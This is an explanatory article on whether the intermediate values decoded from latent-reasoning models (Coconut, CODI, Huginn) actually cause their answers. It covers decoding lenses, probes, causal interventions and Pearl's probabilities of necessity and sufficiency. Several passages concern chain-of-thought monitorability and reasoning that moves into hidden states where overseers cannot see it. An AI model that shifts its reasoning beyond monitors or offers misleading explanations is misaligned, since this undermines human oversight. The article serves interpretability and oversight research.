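# Do decoded latent thoughts cause a language model's answer? Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

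## Latent thoughts and the question of whether the model uses them

A latent thought is a vector of numbers inside a language model that replaces a written reasoning step or carries an intermediate result the model never writes out. Some models produce these vectors because researchers trained them to reason without text, but ordinary models also form intermediate results when they answer immediately. Researchers can often decode the vectors into words or numbers, and the decoding is often correct. For example, halfway through an arithmetic problem, the vector may decode to the correct subtotal. However, a correct decoding does not show whether the model uses that subtotal to reach its answer.

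In one small problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 additional people. The question is how many people are on the team. The expected solution has three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16 newcomers, then 8 + 16 = 24. The 8 and the 16 are intermediate values, and the three equations together form the gold trace, the reference sequence of correct steps. A solver can also get the answer without computing 16, because the team triples when each of its 8 members recruits 2 people, and 8 × 3 = 24.

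### How a language model computes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, that vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Researchers call the resulting running sum at each token position the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of that sum at one layer and one position.

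Positions exchange information through attention. In every layer, attention assigns a weight to each earlier position and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. Information moves only forward through the text, so the position that produces the answer can draw on the whole question. At the top of the stack an output layer, a matrix *W*, converts the last hidden state *hₜ* into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

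*p*(next token) = softmax(*W hₜ*)

The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts again at the bottom of the stack.

This arrangement limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it has to produce a token. Suppose the 8 in the team problem forms at the tenth of twelve layers. Later positions can fetch it through attention, but only in the layers above the tenth, and two layers leave little room for a multiplication and an addition. How far a model can get in a single step is usually called "depth" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Written chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers, gets around the limit. Once the model has written "3 + 5 = 8", the token 8 enters again at the first layer, and all twelve layers are available for whatever comes next. People can also read the written steps.

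### Coconut and CODI

A latent reasoning model keeps the loop and drops the text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built the first of the two main examples, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). In its latent mode the model skips both the output layer and the choice of a token. It takes the last hidden state from the top of the stack and feeds it in at the bottom as the input for the next position. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use the same loop with one addition, a small trained network of two layers through which each vector passes before it re-enters. A single line covers both models, in the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*:

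*eₜ₊₁* = *g*(*hₜ*)

Here *hₜ* is the latent thought at step *t*, *eₜ₊₁* is the next input, and *g* is a small network in CODI and the identity function in Coconut.

On the team problem, the model processes the question and then a special marker that opens latent reasoning. It computes a vector, feeds it back, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, usually six. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model returns to ordinary text and writes the answer, 24. An observer sees only the question and the answer. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that decided when to stop the loop. It did about as well as a fixed number of rounds, which they kept because it was simpler. A two-step problem and a five-step problem therefore get the same number of vectors, and nothing in the architecture assigns a particular step to a particular vector.

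Latent thoughts are appealing partly because they can carry more information than tokens. A single token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a latent thought of 768 numbers can in principle carry far more, including several candidate next steps at once. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that capacity current models use.

Neither model learned to do this unaided. Both got there from written reasoning, by different roads.

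Coconut first trains the model on ordinary worked solutions, then replaces the written steps in stages. Stage *k* replaces the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* latent thoughts, where *c* is the number of thoughts per step. For GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the researchers set *c* to 2 and ran three such stages, which gives six latent thoughts. For the team problem, stage one has the question, two latent thoughts, the text "8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24", and the answer. Stage two has four thoughts followed by "8 + 16 = 24" and the answer. Stage three has six thoughts and the answer, with no equations. A last stage removes any written steps that remain in solutions longer than three steps.

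Hao and colleagues' model reached 34.1% accuracy on GSM8k when they trained it in stages. When they skipped the stages and trained a model directly on questions, latent thoughts and answers, accuracy was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answers without reasoning.

CODI does without stages and uses self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model trains on the question, the written equations and the answer. As student, the same model trains on the question, six latent thoughts and the answer. The overall loss is a weighted sum:

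*L* = α *L*(teacher) + β *L*(student) + γ *L*(distillation)

The first two terms penalise wrong text. The third penalises the absolute difference between the two runs' hidden states, across all layers, at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". The gradient passes only through the student's run, so the student's state moves towards the teacher's. Shen and colleagues chose this position because, by their derivation, the written steps approximately add a shift to its hidden state. A student that learns to produce the same shift from six vectors should be able to answer as if it had seen the equations.

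CODI's training solutions also omit the final equation. If the text had included "8 + 16 = 24", the teacher could have copied the 24 to the answer, and its hidden state at the colon would have held the copied number and little about the reasoning. In CODI's version of the team problem, the written steps stop at 16, so one would look for 8 and 16 among its latent thoughts, but not necessarily 24.

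Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, later evaluated both designs themselves, retraining every model except the GPT-2 version of CODI, for which they used the published weights. Most of their accuracies on GSM8k problems come close to the published ones. The exception is Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, the larger of the two base models, which reached 35.7% against a published 45.3%:

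| Model and source | Base model | Answers at once | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 16.8% | 33.1% | 41.6% |
| Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| CODI, Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 16.8% | 42.2% | 41.6% |
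| CODI, Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 56.0% | 59.4% |

On GPT-2, CODI roughly matches written reasoning with six vectors in place of a few dozen tokens. Some of the gain over answering at once may come from the training data rather than the vectors, because Coconut and CODI saw hundreds of thousands of written solutions in training and the models that answer at once saw none. All of these models are also much smaller than the systems people use every day. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is still modest at four billion parameters.

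Neither training objective has a term that requires any latent thought to hold an 8. Coconut's loss covers only the text that remains after the thoughts, and Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push a thought to compress the step it replaced, only to help predict what follows. At stage one, having an 8 ready would certainly help the model write "8 × 2 = 16", but the model could also add the 3 and the 5 again, since both are still in the question. CODI's distillation term applies to the hidden state at the colon before the answer, regardless of how that state came about.

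Hao and colleagues passed Coconut's first latent thought through the model's own output layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and found that it often decoded to an intermediate value of the calculation. Shen and colleagues reported similar readouts from CODI.

### Hidden steps in ordinary models

A model can compute something it does not write without any special loop. An ordinary model asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "the euro" straight away, without mentioning France. Before Coconut, "latent reasoning" mostly meant hidden computation of this kind. Hao and colleagues review earlier work on it, including a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such two-hop questions and showed that one can recover the unmentioned middle term from the model's hidden states. An ordinary model that answers the team problem immediately may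 likewise form an 8 in some middle layer and use it in a later one. If it follows the gold trace, it has to complete every step, in order, in a single pass through its layers.

A third design, recurrent depth, falls between this case and Coconut's. The model runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when, as Hashim recounts, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of strictly sequential computation in frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By that account, frontier models have somewhat more room for unwritten steps than models from 2023, but not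 an order of magnitude more.

### What a decoded 8 leaves open

Suppose a researcher decodes one of the six latent thoughts in the team problem and gets 8. The model may have computed the 8, stored it, and later multiplied it by 2. But the answer position can attend to the question as well as to the latent thoughts, so the model might instead produce the 8 as a by-product and compute 24 separately from the 3, the 5 and the 2. It might also have determined the answer while processing the question, before the first latent thought existed. The readout is 8 in all three cases because the question fixes both the 8 and the 24. The decoded value and the answer will therefore be correlated across thousands of problems, whether or not one causes the other.

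To separate these explanations, a researcher has to interfere with the computation rather than decode more of it, and see what happens to the 24. Removing the 8 tests whether the thought is necessary, and replacing it with another number tests whether it is sufficient. Aswal and colleagues call latent thoughts "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". A written step has the form of an explanation, even when it is unfaithful, but a vector takes that form only when a researcher chooses a readout and applies it.

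The question matters in practice because much current oversight of AI systems depends on written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that models which reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity, since a monitor can search the text for signs of an intent to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity is imperfect and may not last. Language models now commonly review other models' actions, written reasoning, or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found, in testing models before their release, that several of the properties this kind of review depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*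 (2026) likewise reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes make models more capable without written steps. If more of the reasoning moves into hidden states, overseers may have to fall back on readouts of those states. A readout that is accurate about a value the model ignores would then mislead them by offering a plausible explanation for an action that had a different cause.

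## What "correlated", "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a decoded thought

A causal model makes it possible to say exactly how the rival explanations of a decoded 8 differ. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Three kinds of variable are enough here: the prompt *X*, the latent thoughts *H* and the answer *Y*. For a model with six latent thoughts, and leaving out terms for randomness, the equations in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* are:

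*Hₜ* = *f*(*H*₁, …, *Hₜ₋₁*, *X*)

*Y* = *g*(*H*₁, …, *H*₆, *X*)

Each thought depends on the prompt and on the thoughts before it. The answer depends on the thoughts and also directly on the prompt, because the language model can still read the question when it answers. The causal graph therefore has arrows from the prompt *X* to the thoughts *H*, from *H* to the answer *Y*, and directly from *X* to *Y*.

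The function *g* may ignore some of its inputs. By convention, each equation in a finished causal model includes only the variables that affect its result. The question of whether the language model uses its latent thoughts is therefore whether *H* belongs in the equation for *Y*.

### Seeing a value and setting it

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) explains the same graph with an example about the weather. Rain can lead employees to take umbrellas to work either because they see it or because the forecast predicts it. Forecasts of rain would therefore correlate with umbrellas even if every employee ignored the forecast and looked out of the window. To find out whether the forecast matters, one would have to make the weather station predict sun on a rainy day and count the umbrellas. If fewer people bring one than on other rainy days, the difference is the part of the rain's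 effect that passes through the forecast. In a latent reasoning model, the prompt corresponds to the weather, the decoded 8 to the forecast, and the answer to the umbrella.

Causal theory writes the forced forecast as do(Forecast = sun). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, such an intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, it cuts the arrows that lead into the variable. For a latent thought this gives two different probabilities:

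P(*Y* = 16 | *H* = 8)  and  P(*Y* = 16 | do(*H* = 8))

The first is the share of 16s among the runs in which a researcher finds an 8. Finding an 8 is also evidence about the prompt, which can affect the answer in ways that don't involve the 8. The second is the share of 16s when the researcher puts the 8 there, so the 8 is no longer evidence about the prompt. Experiments usually keep the prompt fixed and change the thoughts. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), which tests models that reason about images, writes the result as P(*y* | do(*z* = *z*′), *x*), where *z* stands for the latent thoughts. Changing one thought can also change later ones. When *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* overwrites the third of six thoughts, the model recomputes the fourth, fifth and sixth from the new value, so any change in the answer may have come through them.

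Comparing runs with the same prompt cannot replace the experiment in Coconut and CODI, because the latent loop involves no random choice and the same prompt always produces the same thoughts. For example, no ordinary run combines the prompt "(3 + 5) × 2" with a thought that holds 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that shows when correlations alone can identify a causal graph, given the order of events. The theorem requires every combination of values to have some probability of occurring. A deterministic model violates that condition no matter how many ordinary runs are collected.

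### Three programs with the same readout

In the team problem, the number of newcomers is (*a* + *b*) × *c*, which is 16 for the inputs 3, 5 and 2. Here are three programs that compute it. Each stores *a* + *b* in a slot, and a perfect readout shows the slot's contents.

CHAIN adds 3 and 5, stores 8 in the slot, and multiplies whatever the slot holds by 2. FORK also stores 8 but never reads it, and computes its answer from the prompt as 3 × 2 + 5 × 2. BACKUP works like CHAIN when the slot holds a number and like FORK when it is empty.

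| Program | Readout | Answer | Answer with the 8 removed | Answer with 8 set to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN | 8 | 16 | none | 18 |
| FORK | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| BACKUP | 8 | 16 | 16 | 18 |

Decoding cannot tell the three programs apart. Removal separates CHAIN from the other two but gives the same result for FORK, which ignores the 8, and BACKUP, which uses it. Setting the slot to 9 separates FORK from BACKUP. The 18 is better evidence than a mere change in the answer, since many kinds of damage could stop a program from producing 16, but few would make it produce exactly 9 × 2. (Comparing a whole network with a program in this way, variable by variable, is called causal abstraction.)

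BACKUP is an example of what philosophers call preemption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but if she had not thrown it, Billy would have thrown his own and broken the window anyway. One proposed solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, and then remove Suzy's throw. The window then stays whole. The equivalent experiment on BACKUP is to disable the fallback and then delete the 8. BACKUP then fails to give the answer, whereas FORK, which has no fallback to disable, still gives 16. This experiment is harder on a real network because nobody knows in advance where a fallback might be, and researchers have found this kind of redundancy in real models.

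Sufficiency is also conditional. An 8 in CHAIN's slot is sufficient for 16 only if *c* is 2 and the program can still read it. If *c* were 3, the same 8 would lead to 24, and if *c* were missing, it would lead to no answer. This matters for experiments on latent thoughts because one vector may carry several values. A researcher who overwrites a vector to change 8 to 9 may also erase a stored 2, and then conclude from the garbled answer that the 8 had no role.

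Real models can also behave unlike any of the three programs. Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, tested LatentChem, a language model that produces latent thoughts about a molecule before it describes or modifies the molecule. When they gave the model the thoughts it had produced for a different molecule, its score on 200 descriptions changed by only −0.0024, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. When they blocked access to the thoughts, the score fell from 0.1558 to 0.0610. The model therefore needed latent thoughts, but it hardly mattered which molecule they came from. A single sequence of thoughts, averaged over 40 other molecules and used for every input, worked as well as the thoughts the model had produced for each input.

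Much of the fall seems to come from the layout of the response. Without latent thoughts, the model wrote numbered steps followed by a final answer of about 17 words, down from about 123. The metric scores only the final answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the thoughts work like a soft prompt, a set of vectors that steers a model the same way for every input. They also caution that an unchanged score after a swap may mean either that the model doesn't use the information in the thoughts or that it gets the same information elsewhere. This caution applies to FORK too.

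### How difficulty alone produces a correlation

The readout is always right in the three programs, but real readouts are sometimes wrong. If a model answers correctly more often when the intermediate value decodes correctly, that alone doesn't show that it uses the value, because a hard problem can make both the intermediate value and the answer wrong.

Suppose a researcher has 4,000 problems, half easy and half hard. The readout and the answer are each correct 95% of the time on easy problems and 20% of the time on hard ones. Within each half, the two successes are statistically independent, and neither affects the other.

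| | Readout correct | …and answer right | Readout wrong | …and answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (2,000) | 1,900 | 1,805 | 100 | 95 |
| Hard (2,000) | 400 | 80 | 1,600 | 320 |
| All (4,000) | 2,300 | 1,885 (82%) | 1,700 | 415 (24%) |

The answer is right in 82% of the cases with a correct readout and in 24% of the others. This 58-point gap looks like strong evidence that the intermediate value affects the answer, but in this example it comes entirely from the mix of problems, because a correct readout is a sign that the problem was probably easy. If the researcher made every intermediate value correct, 57.5% of the answers would be right, the same percentage as if she made every one wrong.

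Sorting the problems by difficulty removes the gap in this example because difficulty has only two levels and the researcher knows the level of each problem. In practice she would have to use a stand-in, such as the number of steps in the gold trace. Two three-step problems can differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model, and sorting by a coarse measure of a common cause generally leaves part of the correlation in place. A correlation that survives such sorting is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the decoded value. Whether or not the model uses it, a readout that goes wrong on hard problems could still help users spot unreliable answers.

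### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

In 1999 Pearl turned "necessary" and "sufficient" into probabilities, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much different kinds of data reveal about them. The definitions use variables with two values. Let *x* mean that the slot holds 8 and *x*′ that it holds 9, and let *y* mean that the answer is 16 and *y*′ that it is something else. Write *Y*[*x*] for the answer the program would give if someone set the slot to *x*. Then:

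PN = P(*Y*[*x*′] = *y*′ | *x*, *y*)

PS = P(*Y*[*x*] = *y* | *x*′, *y*′)

PNS = P(*Y*[*x*] = *y* and *Y*[*x*′] = *y*′)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance, among cases where the slot held 8 and the answer was 16, that the answer would not have been 16 without the 8. Courts ask a question of this form when they decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance, among cases that had neither the 8 nor the 16, that putting in the 8 would have produced the 16. Health officials ask about PS when they want to know what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a case would give 16 with the 8 and a different answer without it.

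Applying these to the programs requires more than one problem, because calculating PS requires cases where the slot does not hold 8. We use four equally likely prompts: (3 + 5) × 2, (3 + 5) × 3, (4 + 5) × 2 and (4 + 5) × 3. The table also gives PN when the alternative to 8 is an empty slot.

| Program | PN, 8 against 9 | PN, 8 against an empty slot | PS of 8 for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN | 1 | 1 | ½ |
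| FORK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BACKUP | 1 | 0 | ½ |

PN depends on what replaces the 8. For BACKUP, PN is 1 if a 9 replaces it and 0 if the slot is left empty, so "the 8 is necessary" is only meaningful once the alternative is specified. PS is ½ for CHAIN and BACKUP because the two prompts without an 8 have different multipliers. Putting in an 8 changes the answer from 18 to 16 in one prompt and from 27 to 24 in the other. If every prompt multiplied by 2, PS would be 1. PS therefore depends on the benchmark's problems as well as on the program.

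Tian and Pearl show that, without intervention, observations are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for either PN or PS. Epidemiologists often estimate PN with the excess risk ratio, which is 1 minus the success rate without the supposed cause divided by the success rate with it. In the difficulty example that gives 1 − 24/82, or about 70%, but the true value is zero. The formula is valid only if nothing else affects both variables and the supposed cause never prevents the effect. In the example, difficulty affects both variables.

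Experiments narrow the range, but their averages can leave some of it open. In the difficulty example, a researcher who knew only the observed counts and that the success rate was 57.5% under either intervention could bound PN between 0 and 22%. She could not rule out that wrong intermediate values make some answers wrong and equally many others right. Medical researchers often cannot narrow the range further, because a patient either took the drug or did not. A language model can run on the same prompt twice, once as usual and once with the thought changed, with any random choices held the same. Researchers can therefore measure PN directly by collecting the runs in which thought and answer were both correct, changing the thought, and counting how many answers fail. They can measure PS by collecting the runs in which both were wrong, inserting the correct value, and counting how many answers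 become correct.

Published figures often measure something slightly different. To test necessity, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one latent thought to zero and reports the share of all problems on which the answer changes. That share includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which PN excludes. The study uses "sufficiency" to mean how many latent steps the model has to run before the correct answer can be decoded. An answer could become decodable after two steps because the model took it straight from the prompt, so this measure does not show that any thought produced the answer.

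### Causal sufficiency in causal discovery

Readers who look up "causal sufficiency" will mostly find an unrelated meaning from causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causal graphs from data. *Causal discovery and inference* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2016) calls a set of variables causally sufficient if it includes every direct common cause of any two of its members. In the difficulty example, the pair "readout correct" and "answer right" is not causally sufficient, but adding difficulty makes it so. A standard causal discovery algorithm called PC assumes causal sufficiency, while a slower one called FCI allows for hidden common causes (*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, 2026).

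Neither meaning implies the other. Even if a researcher recorded every common cause of FORK's slot and FORK's answer, the 8 would still not produce a 16. She can also show that CHAIN's 8 produces a 16 without recording any common causes, because her intervention stops them from affecting the slot.

### Harding's criteria for representation

When an 8 is decoded, people also say that the model "represents" the subtotal. This sounds like a claim that the model uses the subtotal, but often the only evidence is the readout. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a stricter standard, under which a model's hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the states can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from the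 philosophy of cognitive science and calls them building blocks for a theory, rather than a strict definition.

Each criterion has a test. The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property from the hidden states with low error on new examples. CHAIN, FORK and BACKUP all pass this test.

An ablation can test whether a model uses a property if it meets two conditions. It has to make the property harder to recover for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the later layers read the state, and it has to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. The first condition guards against erasing one copy of the 8 while the model reads another. The second guards against damaging other information. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [MASK]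 at us", where a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". An edit meant to erase whether each noun is singular or plural might also scramble the model's analysis of the grammar, and the resulting errors would be little evidence that the model uses grammatical number. Because no one can check every probe or every other property in practice, Harding accepts that experiments only approximate the conditions, and that representation is therefore a matter of degree.

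To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects a state instead of erasing it. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the state so that probes decode "noun", while leaving everything else unchanged, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, if CHAIN mistakenly stores 9 and answers 18, correcting the slot to 8 fixes the answer. The same correction in FORK has no effect, because FORK's answer does not depend on the number in its slot.

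If the ablation empties BACKUP's slot, the fallback takes over and the output does not get worse, so BACKUP fails the test for use. But correcting a mistaken 9 in the slot repairs the answer, so BACKUP must use the slot. A failed ablation test is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a value, at least until someone has tried a correction or a swap.

Other philosophers have questioned whether the misrepresentation criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity as its criteria and finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the criterion, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing about why a system fails. For decoded thoughts, the BACKUP example is a reason to keep at least the test that goes with the criterion.

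*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes claims about a model less general and so less useful as explanations. This is a drawback, but current latent reasoning models may not support more general claims. Aswal and colleagues removed latent thoughts from several of these models and found that whether the models still performed well depended on the task.

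## How intermediate answers are decoded, and how well they track correct reasoning

Researchers mostly decode intermediate values with the logit lens, the tuned lens or a linear probe, each of which turns a hidden state into scores for words or numbers. These methods make different assumptions about how the state stores a value, so they can give different results for the same state.

### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the linear probe

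The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The last hidden state is the sum of an earlier hidden state *h* and the updates from all later layers. The logit lens leaves those updates out and applies the output layer *W* directly to *h*:

LogitLens(*h*) = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*)

Decoding applies LayerNorm to the vector, as the model does before its output layer, and produces one score per token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, early layers often decode to nonsense, middle layers to plausible guesses, and later layers to something close to the final prediction.

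The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format that the output layer reads, which isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, but the lens would return nonsense. A garbled readout is therefore weak evidence that a value is missing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens works poorly on several model families. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

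To correct for such differences, Belrose and colleagues give each layer its own matrix *A* and vector *b*, which translate the hidden state before the logit lens reads it:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*A h* + *b*)

The tuned lens assumes that a linear map *A* plus a constant *b* is enough to translate between layers. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, training does little to reward the lens for learning anything the model has not computed. However, the same target favours whatever the model is about to output, and the model often does not output intermediate values at all.

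A linear probe does not use the vocabulary at all. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a small classifier on a network's hidden states to see what each layer makes available. For a subtotal *v*, the probe is:

*p*(*v* | *h*) = softmax(*U h* + *c*)ᵥ

The researcher fits *U* and *c* to hidden states from problems with known subtotals. A probe can decode a value that neither lens can, but it can also do part of the computation itself. Suppose a state encodes the 3 and 5 from the team problem as magnitudes *a* and *b*. A probe can give each candidate *v* the score 2*v*(*a* + *b*) − *v*², which is linear in *a* and *b* and highest at *v* = *a* + *b*. It would then output 8 even if the model had never added the two numbers.

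Most studies of Coconut and CODI decode latent thoughts with the logit lens. In both methods, these thoughts come from the model's final layer, so the lens skips no layers and returns the token the model would have written if it had been producing text at that point. Training never required text there, so researchers have to test whether the tokens mean anything.

### Early readings of CODI and Huginn

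Shen and colleagues took the problems that CODI answered correctly and checked whether the reference solution's intermediate results appeared among the top five decoded tokens. They did in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. Because the researchers left out wrong answers, these figures don't show whether correct intermediate results are decoded more often when the final answer is correct. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to write only the kind of numbers decoded from CODI, such as "20, 7, 27", before answering. It reached 34.0% accuracy, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The latent thoughts may therefore carry useful information that the decoded numbers leave out, although the difference in training could also explain the gap.

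The team problem comes from Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and decoded the 8 from its third latent thought and the 16 from its fifth. Most of the other thoughts decoded to nothing recognisable. Across 1,000 prompts built from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probability even when the model answered incorrectly. They called this evidence "suggestive but not causal" and then intervened on the vectors.

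A blog post, *latent reasoning sprint 1*, applied a tuned lens to the same model and problem and found a 10 in several latent thoughts, besides the 8 and the 16. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the question, but the post takes 10 to be the final answer and concludes that the model stores its answer early. A follow-up, *latent reasoning sprint 2*, trained a linear probe to tell intermediate results from final answers. About 80% of the examples were intermediate results, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always guessing "intermediate".

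*Scratchpad Thinking*, a workshop paper, describes a cycle in CODI's thoughts in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2, but no clear alternation on Llama and none in Coconut.

On longer chains, many intermediate steps can't be decoded. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained CODI on sequences of modular arithmetic in which every step depends on the one before. When the modulus was composite, they could usually decode only the last state of a long sequence, and occasionally the last two. A composite modulus sometimes lets a model discard most of the history. Modulo 10, for example, five times a number depends only on whether the number is odd or even. When the modulus was prime, which removes such shortcuts, CODI's accuracy fell sharply. CODI may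 therefore never have computed the states that couldn't be decoded.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate values in Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent-depth model. Huginn passes each position through two opening blocks, then repeatedly through a loop of four blocks, and then through two closing blocks called the coda. The researchers compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs the hidden state through the closing blocks before decoding it. After the fourth block of the loop, the logit lens returned tokens such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first block, the pattern reversed and the logit lens returned numbers.

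Lu and colleagues then chose the best block for each lens and followed problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 through 16 rounds of the loop. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen towards the top of the decoded list before the final answer, 7. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few rounds, with no clear delay between them. The two swapped ranks around the sixth round in most examples, which the team left for later work. They found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning but did not rule it out, since it might be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly, so it may also have done little such reasoning.

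A 30-hour research project, *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, gives a more optimistic account of Huginn. With the coda lens, the third token of the answer to 732 + 359 changed from a wrong 0 to a correct 9 between rounds 22 and 23. However, Huginn normally uses the coda to produce its output at the end of the loop, so the lens shows what the model would answer if it stopped at a given round, which is different from an intermediate value.

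### Searching backwards for a known trace

Most of these studies looked for individual numbers, and several used a handful of examples. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for whole solutions on 1,194 GSM8k test problems, both when the model answered correctly and when it didn't. They left out two logic datasets because stopping the latent reasoning early hardly changed the models' answers on them.

The backward search starts from the gold trace. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search first checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. It then looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens of the latent thoughts, and for the numbers that produce each of them at still earlier positions. The search succeeds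 for Coconut on GPT-2, where one thought decodes to 3 and 10 and the next to 30, and a later thought decodes to 5 and 8 and the next to 40.

Many problems have more than one valid solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative traces from another dataset, for a median of five per problem. They ran two versions of the search. The strict version requires the latent thoughts to contain every number in the trace. The looser one takes numbers from the question as given, so in Carmen's problem only the 30 and the 40 have to appear.

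| | Question numbers allowed | Question numbers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, correct answers | 93% | 65% |
| Other three models, correct answers | 65–71% | 8–17% |
| All four models, wrong answers | 24–36% | |
| Random traces, best of five | 2–8% | |

Coconut on GPT-2 often copies the numbers it is about to use into its latent thoughts. The other models mostly store only results, which is why their figures drop sharply when the search excludes question numbers. They may still reason the same way, because a model can get the 5 and the 8 from the question through attention. But the looser search requires less than the phrase "a complete reasoning trace" suggests, since for a correctly answered two-step problem it needs to find only one intermediate number. The success rate also falls as the number of steps increases, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut on GPT-2,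 and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

The random traces come from other problems with the same number of steps. Their low rate shows that the top-ten lists don't contain just any number. But they are a weak control, because a trace from another problem mostly uses numbers that aren't in this question. A stronger control would combine the question's own numbers incorrectly, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen.

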